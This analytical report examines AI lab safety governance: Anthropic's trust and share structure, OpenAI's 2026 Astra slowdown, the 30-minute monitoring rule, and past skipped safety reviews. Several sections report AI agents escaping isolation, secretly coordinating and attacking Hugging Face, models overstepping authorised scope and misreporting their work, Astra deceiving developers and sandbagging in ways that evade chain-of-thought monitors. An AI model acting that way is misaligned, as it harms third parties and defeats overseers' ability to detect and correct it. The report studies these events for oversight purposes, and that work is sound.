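The trustees had no right to order a limited release, so Anthropic's leaders could have refused. The trustees' part in the decision was therefore informal influence, although their power over board seats may have made executives more willing to listen. The case is the best public evidence that the trust has affected a release, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic would otherwise have acted differently.

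The trustees have had other chances to influence safety decisions. For example, Anthropic's board has to consult them before it changes the RSP, which it rewrote in February 2026. Their advice is not public. The trust may therefore be ceremonial on releases, or it may have influenced them quietly through advice. It has clearly used its formal authority to choose board members, but no one outside Anthropic can say whether those directors have voted differently than directors picked by shareholders would have.

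### The 2024 argument that the trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch argued in 2024 that the trust might be unable to do anything shareholders disliked. Its main evidence was a disclosure by Anthropic and the trust's designers that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Neither had published the size of that majority. If Amazon and Google held enough shares, a few investors might be able to abolish the trust. The threat alone could keep the trustees quiet, so shareholders might never need to use the power.

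Morley and colleagues defended the provision as a failsafe. The trust was a new kind of body, and its trustees might behave in unforeseen ways. If shareholders could never intervene, a serious design mistake would be permanent. The required majority would rise over time, as Anthropic learned how the trust worked and its AI became more powerful. Their argument for some kind of failsafe is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the company kept the percentage secret. AI Lab Watch suspected that the details were weak and would make Anthropic look bad.

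Later reports put the majority at 85% of shareholders' voting power. If that is right, the trust was safer from Amazon and Google than AI Lab Watch feared. Google's stake was about 14%, based on Nolan's (2026) estimate that it was worth roughly $135 billion in June 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Even if all those shares had carried votes, the two companies would have had about 26% and needed another 59% from other shareholders.

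An 85% rule also means that anyone with more than 15% of the votes can save the trust. Amazon and Google, with 26% between them, could have protected it even if every other shareholder opposed it. The rule doesn't protect the trust from a proposal that nearly all shareholders support, and investors might unite against the trust if it cost them a great deal of money. Fortune (2026) called the provision a "kill switch", although the academic paper Fortune was reporting on described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's.

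AI Lab Watch had also worried about a clause that lets Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders "enforce" the trust. This now looks like a smaller problem, because the right to enforce the trust's rules doesn't include a right to tell the trustees whom to elect. The trust has a purpose but no named beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke its rules, and Delaware law lets this kind of trust give that role to someone else.

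The trust's appointments since 2024 have shown that it would elect directors, but other doubts lasted longer. In October 2026, shortly before the securities filing, loops noted that the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might restrict how the trust chooses directors, were still unpublished. The company's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement.

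### What the public offering changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Just before the share sale, the company was to issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, no matter how many other shares exist. The public can buy Class A stock, which carries the remaining 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has no vote except where the law requires one.

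The founders' share makes them central to any attempt to remove the trust. If the co-founders can't reach a majority decision on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose that the 85% rule still applies and covers all of these votes. The support that a proposal to remove the trust would need from Class A shares then depends on the founders:

| The founders' position | Class A votes needed to remove the trust |
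|---|---|
| They vote to remove it | About 70% |
| They can't agree | 85% |
| They vote to keep it | Removal is impossible |

The 70% is 34.9 of the 49.9 percentage points of voting power that Class A holds, which would bring the founders' 50.1% to 85%. The founders' own Class A shares, about 240 million each and roughly a tenth of the company in total, would count towards that 70%. If the rule counts all voting power and not only the votes cast, a shareholder who doesn't vote helps to keep the trust.

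Outside investors therefore can't remove the trust while the founders support it. The trust is more vulnerable in a dispute where the founders and investors both oppose it. If the trust's directors delayed a lucrative model and the founders thought its risks were exaggerated, many investors would vote with the founders.

Mowshowitz instead reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them. If he is right, the 85% figure is out of date or describes only one of several ways to overrule it. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which gives them a vote on a few specified matters. Anthropic's staff might be able to help overrule the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 before the board would reverse its decision to dismiss Altman. The voters would include Anthropic's safety staff, few of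 whom have any other formal authority, but also many people whose savings depend on the share price.

The founders also gained more say over the board. Investors used to elect one director, but the founders' majority now normally decides every seat that the trust doesn't fill. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from its usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

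Even without votes, public shareholders can apply pressure by selling their shares. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. But Mowshowitz estimated its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic has to raise more money to pay for them, investors who dislike the trust's decisions could demand better terms or refuse to invest. Trustees would then have to consider whether a delay could leave the company short of money, even though they own no shares.

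Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law lets its directors weigh other interests against the price when they receive a takeover offer. Twitter's directors, by contrast, had little choice but to sell to Elon Musk because he offered so much more than the company was worth, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The trust is unusually well placed to affect a sale because it must receive notice before most of the shares change hands, and a large takeover takes months. But experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society, so its directors could defend either accepting or refusing an offer.

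The founders will lose their extra votes when the Class F share disappears, which happens once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's Class T stock has no expiry date, so the trust would still choose the majority of directors, and public shareholders would choose the rest. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by shareholders to replace the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. By then the trustees may have changed, since they serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

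## What delayed or stopped OpenAI's Astra models in 2026?

OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, partly because its Preparedness Framework required it to and partly because other OpenAI models had just broken into another company's systems. In late September, the company cancelled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about the model's behavior. No public account names the person who decided to cancel it.

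### The August timeline

OpenAI imposed the first restrictions before anyone there had concluded that Astra might be dangerous. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then checked each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume.

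OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

The later dates come from the same announcement and two others, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the September post *Path to Astra*:

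- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
- On 18 August, it disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.
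- On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how late Astra was. If the company planned to release it on or after 7 August, the delay was at most 27 days.

### What the framework required

The Preparedness Framework required a halt at the Critical level, but OpenAI had to work out which safeguards would be enough to end it. OpenAI announced the first safeguards on 7 August, along with the Critical finding, and paused only the work that did not meet them. Smaller-scale training and testing continued. This partial halt seems to fit the framework's wording, which lets development continue once the safeguards exist. It also means OpenAI largely decides how much work a halt covers and how long it lasts.

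The new safeguards included stronger isolation for code that models write, encryption of Astra's saved versions, and monitoring of Astra's tool use. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that an Astra model must pass before employees can use it widely. The company acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The cyber thresholds measure a model's abilities, but the Hugging Face incident had shown what models might do without being told to.

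Deciding whether Astra was Critical also took judgement. A model can qualify either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

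Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI took the stricter view, although a manager who wanted to avoid the Critical label could have pointed to that finding or argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems.

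The formal label probably delayed very little, because OpenAI had already restarted its large training run and released Astra two days later. The suspicion OpenAI announced on 7 August had more effect, because it was enough to trigger the new controls.

### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total. It estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much computing power as running them, although this varied a lot between types of work. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

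Safety measures continued to limit the use of Astra after launch. OpenAI added similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and warned that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also initially limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under the normal safeguards and 92% with special access, so security researchers without that access got a much less useful product.

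### The 30-minute rule

The most direct power OpenAI gave its staff in August was over work in progress. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern.

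If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule gives staff a default right to stop work. Being unsure is a sufficient reason, and they don't have to convince an executive that something is wrong, as the Columbia engineers did. The rule also applies at a point where stopping is relatively easy. Pausing a test for an afternoon is far less disruptive than postponing a launch, so leaders have less reason to resent it, although interrupting a very large training run could be expensive.

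The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. From 7 August, OpenAI also required monitoring for all other internal uses of Astra with tools.

OpenAI's announcement leaves out what happens if the three teams disagree, who can restart the activity, and whether an executive can overrule a pause. The research team may well include people who want the run to finish. OpenAI also described the rule as its "current implementation", so the company can change it more easily than it could change a commitment in the framework.

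Staff can use this right only if the monitor raises an alert. OpenAI tested monitoring by telling Astra to do badly on a set of questions on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught this less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this unprompted. The 30-minute rule is therefore better suited to an agent that visibly attacks a network than to one that quietly underperforms.

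### How much of the delay came from the written threshold?

OpenAI presented its 7 August announcement as an example of its framework working as intended. But earlier that week Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, had told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. The company had not yet concluded that Astra might be Critical.

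The Hugging Face incident explains the two-week training pause better than the threshold does. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that the pause came after the incident and was meant to harden its training systems. It has not said when the pause began. In August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the whole programme, but it is hard to accept for the pause.

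The threshold better explains the measures that applied only to Astra, such as the extra monitoring from 7 August, the suspended work and the delayed release. OpenAI might have taken some of these steps anyway, since a second break-in by a stronger model would have been a disaster for the company. But the framework already specified what should happen, so carrying on as normal would have meant breaking a published commitment.

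Nobody seems to have tried to override the pause. Sam Altman publicly backed it, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The episode is good evidence that a written rule can shape what a willing chief executive does. It is still unknown whether the framework could restrain an unwilling one.

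Government pressure was probably a smaller factor. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, and the government was still working out how to review new models. Staff may have exerted more pressure. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused.

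Commercial interests mostly favoured speed. Anthropic had pulled ahead over the previous year, with annualised revenue reportedly above $65 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). Four days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Competition may also have influenced when the slowdown ended. Astra came out in the same week as updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). No direct evidence shows that OpenAI cut its safety work short to keep up.

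### A weakness that did not stop the release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had found the model harder to monitor than Sol. Staff monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent.

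Outside researchers were worried too. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used a new design in which part of its reasoning never appears in ordinary language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues complained that the first press report on the design had caused undue alarm.

OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that Astra behaved better, even if its reasoning was harder to check. In one test, the company gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left nearby systems open as bait. Sol tried to break into those systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that the lack of failures in such tests did not show that the model was reliable elsewhere.

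The loss of monitorability was at least as relevant to the Hugging Face incident as the cyber scores, but OpenAI did not identify any threshold that this loss had crossed. This may be why it led to disclosure and further research rather than another delay. The public record does not show whether OpenAI staff asked for another delay.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed it the same day. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises the Journal's report, says that OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

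Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope a user had authorised and at accurately reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These faults are more dangerous together. If an agent deletes files it had no permission to touch and leaves this out of its report, the user may not find out until much later.

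Jain also said that the model had become more persistent, in a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Persistence helps an agent get past obstacles it is allowed to work around, but it is harmful when the obstacle is a security control. OpenAI did not make clear at the time how large the two regressions were.

News organisations disagreed about whether this was a delay or a cancellation. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI gave up on GPT-6.1 Astra as a product but said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. The company lost the October launch and some of the later training, but kept the base model, which was the most expensive part.

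OpenAI had separately paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

Despite the training halt, OpenAI kept launching products built on models it had already finished. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper than Astra, on 22 September, the same week as the halt. On 29 September, a day after the cancellation, it introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

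### Who decided?

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the result, but the reports do not establish that either made the final decision. CBS News reported only that the company had "chosen" not to release the model. Under the framework, the decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership unless the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stepped in. Altman or another executive most likely accepted the researchers' advice.

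If so, the researchers had considerable informal influence. The case passes most of the tests of whether a channel changed a decision. OpenAI had planned to launch in October, dropping the plan was costly, and a named official tied the change to specific test results. The evidence doesn't show what happened inside the company. An executive may have resisted until the researchers insisted, or everyone may have agreed as soon as they saw the scores.

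The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) appears only in the record of GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI's system card for the model mentions the group's recommendation, followed by leadership's "determination that these safeguards are sufficient". This suggests that the SAG supported the launch, but OpenAI did not publish the recommendation or any earlier requests for more tests. The three announcements about the August slowdown and the Critical finding do not mention the group, although its job is to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

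None of those announcements mentions the SSC either. The committee could have asked for either delay, and Kolter has treated its proceedings as confidential, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that the committee did nothing. Paul Christiano had joined it less than three weeks before the GPT-6.1 decision, but no public evidence connects him to the outcome.

### Why give up an October launch?

The framework explains the September decision less convincingly than the August one. OpenAI did not say that GPT-6.1 Astra had crossed a new threshold, and it had already released a Critical model. The framework may still have mattered indirectly, because OpenAI had justified releasing GPT-6 Astra partly by arguing that the model was unlikely to exceed its authority. A successor with similar cyber abilities that was more likely to do so would have been much harder to defend in a Safeguards Report.

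Recent incidents made the test results harder to dismiss. OpenAI's agents had just gone beyond their instructions on real government websites, and the new model was more likely to do the same kind of thing. Without those incidents, managers might have shipped the model and promised to improve it later, but now they would have been accepting a danger they had already seen cause trouble.

The timing also suited OpenAI politically. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend. Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down, and cancelling a model gave those calls some credibility. But OpenAI cancelled it on the day of its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, and Jackson thought investors were already reacting badly to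 talk of unsafe models. Given these drawbacks, it seems unlikely that the decision was a publicity stunt.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was easier for OpenAI than abandoning the original Astra would have been, because it meant skipping one update in a fast series rather than holding back the flagship. OpenAI had released three GPT-6 models in September, so customers still had something new to buy. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the company as releasing models at "breakneck speed".

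The faults were also commercial problems. Businesses don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work, so a product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might have cancelled the model too. The researchers' concerns are still the best-supported cause, but because of this overlap, the case is weaker evidence of their power than a dispute over a model that customers wanted would be.

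### Should a company make these decisions alone?

Jackson agreed with OpenAI's decision but thought the company should not have been the one to make it. He cited its repeated failures to contain its own models and its reported weeks-long delay in telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. More fundamentally, every AI company profits from having the best model on the market. OpenAI might keep behaving well while a rival uses the time to catch up.

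Several academics commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had made it. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing down was beside the point and governments should set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people were debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

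A company needs nobody's permission to keep an unsafe product off the market, so this argument applies mainly to the models that OpenAI releases. GPT-6 Astra is therefore a better example than its cancelled successor. OpenAI had called it the company's most aligned model to date, but on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, the AI Security Institute reported that it had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

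The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other, because they come from different tests. Astra also often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real life. However, the institute noted that it attacked some targets it had described as real. A regulator with the right to delay the release could have waited for these findings and asked OpenAI to explain them. It would also have needed to give its testers more time than they had, which would have delayed the launch of a model that OpenAI's leadership already considered safe enough.

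## When have safety reviews been skipped or overruled?

The best-documented failures all involve OpenAI, and they happened in four ways. Its partner Microsoft tested a model that the reviewers had not approved. Executives went ahead despite warnings. OpenAI decided that a safety rule did not apply to a model, though critics thought it plainly did. And in 2026, staff noticed AI agents misbehaving weeks before a serious break-in, but the people in charge of the response did not learn what the agents were doing. A formal veto would have helped most when executives rejected a warning.

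### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review powerful new models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release until March 2023. The DSB had not approved the test.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) learned of Microsoft's tests in India from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. He said the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that it had included results from an early version of GPT-4 in small tests without a prior review.

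The journalist Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

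The tests were small, and there is no evidence that they seriously harmed anyone, but they may have contained a useful warning. When Microsoft opened the new Bing to a much larger audience in February 2023, the chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and the company had to limit the length of conversations.

The Deployment Safety Board had more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has today, because it could approve releases rather than only advise on them. But Microsoft already had the model and could run it on its own servers, so the board's approval mattered only if Microsoft asked for it.

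### Did GPT-4 Turbo need approval?

In 2023 a dispute arose over whether the DSB had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced that November. Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip DSB review. Hagey reported that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

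At the 2026 trial, Elon Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. Molo asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission.

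Murati's testimony is direct evidence of what Altman told her, but Molo's question is not evidence that the review never happened. Altman could also have misunderstood his lawyers, since it isn't obvious whether an improved version of a model the board has already reviewed should count as a new model.

Whatever Altman believed, a false claim that the lawyers have cleared a model is an effective way to avoid a review, because the reviewers never receive the model and nobody has to overrule them. Murati caught the error by asking the lawyer directly, which a more junior employee might not have felt able to do.

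### One week to test GPT-4o

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to test its most capable models for catastrophic risks before releasing them. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the preparedness team had to fit its tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet the launch date of 13 May. OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper.

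OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the week had been enough time to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them and the team was rethinking its approach.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that some safety staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results. Their first analysis, based on incomplete data, suggested that GPT-4o was safe enough. In a later analysis, finished after the launch, they reportedly found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. The scorecard OpenAI published in August 2024 rated persuasion as Medium, a level at which the framework still allowed release.

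OpenAI therefore did not break the framework's rule on which models it could release. The framework set no minimum time for testing, so managers could comply with it and still give testers too little time to find a problem. The Safety and Security Committee did not exist yet. Zico Kolter says its requests for data have since delayed several models, so rushing the tests in the same way would now be harder, though not impossible.

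### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, as did the A/B tests, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of everyone else. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results over the testers' impressions, a decision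 it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI said its testers had been more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the warning had been clearer. Its sources said that the team responsible for the model's behaviour thought the new version was too eager to validate users, and that staff had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. The version did well in the A/B tests partly because its users were more likely to come back.

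The expert testers were overruled for the reason Aghion and Tirole's distinction between hard and soft information would suggest. An executive could check a chart of user reactions but had to take a tester's feeling on trust. The testers could not rely on the Preparedness Framework, because flattery was not one of the dangers it tracked. OpenAI also had no automated test for sycophancy that could have backed their feeling with a number.

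After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if staff can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good
- let some users try updates early and comment on them
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

OpenAI's 2025 promise to block releases over faults in a model's behaviour makes it easier for a tester to persuade the company to hold a model back. It doesn't give the tester the right to decide, and OpenAI did not say who would make the final decision. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over such faults, as the promise would have required, but its public explanations did not mention the promise.

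### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" rule

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards at that level in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI faced possible fines because California had just made it illegal for large developers to break their own published frameworks.

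OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't necessary. It interpreted the framework as requiring them only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the safety report published with the model. It concluded from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and said that internal experts, including the SAG, had confirmed this.

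Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks on its own.

OpenAI's interpretation has a sensible rationale, since a model that can hack but soon loses track of what it is doing is less likely to cause great harm on its own. The timing is harder to defend, because the company published the interpretation alongside the model that depended on it.

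OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently with GPT-5.3-Codex than with ChatGPT agent, which got the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure GPT-5.3-Codex's long-range autonomy, but accepted indirect tests as a reason to omit the safeguards. Under the earlier approach, it would probably have had to add them.

The company has not published the SAG's reasoning, so the group may have given its support because of the evidence or because leadership wanted to catch up with Anthropic in coding. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation, and seven months later Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as one that "some have claimed".

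### What staff knew before the Hugging Face break-in

The most serious failure came that summer, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

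OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that its staff had several chances to see the trouble coming:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alarm went off. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, who were using the message board and moving through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the evaluation.
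- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service and knocked it out, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the holes they knew about.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.

The agents were back on the internet the next day and had a new message board within hours. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

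### The advice of 27 June

OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue. One likely reason is that suspicious activity looked less alarming in a hacking test, where hacking is expected. The responders understood much of what was happening, but they seem to have treated it as a security problem inside a test. The more worrying fact was that agents meant to work alone were cooperating to get around their restrictions.

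OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it may require alignment specialists as well as security specialists. Its account doesn't mention any alignment researcher advising on 27 June.

Stopping the evaluation that day would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried it out belonged to later evaluations and used a different flaw, which nobody at OpenAI knew about. But a halt would have cut short a week in which agents gained lasting control of the software service. Someone would also have had to decide whether it was safe to start again, and might have asked about the message board.

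An earlier warning might have had more effect. The model behind most of the attack was still in training when agents discovered the message board and the route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. If the team that noticed the behaviour in late May had got the training stopped or changed, the model might have been less likely to repeat it in July.

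### The restart on 7 July

By early July, two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The company had fixed a software flaw, but the agents still sought outside help with their tests and found another way to get it.

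The restart was the last clear chance to prevent the attack, since the evaluations that produced the attack began on 7 July. OpenAI has not named the person who approved the restart or described the evidence that person saw. The company plans to clarify who may approve "restoration" after an incident, which suggests that this was unclear at the time.

The information had spread beyond one or two teams. Several researchers told METR's investigators that the models had tended since at least May to set up improvised message boards, and Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Many people may have known a little, and each may have thought the behaviour too familiar to report.

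The account of how staff handled the warnings, including who knew what and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI, whose staff made the decisions. METR did not independently confirm it. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied mainly what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope.

### Two employees who asked for better monitoring

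Months before the break-in, two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times. The reporters had seen the messages. The headline is slightly unfair to the executives, because they answered the warning and decided that speed was more important.

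According to Yang's (2026) summary of the investigation for the Chinese news site DoNews, the two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Other employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns, but recognised that it needed to improve faster.

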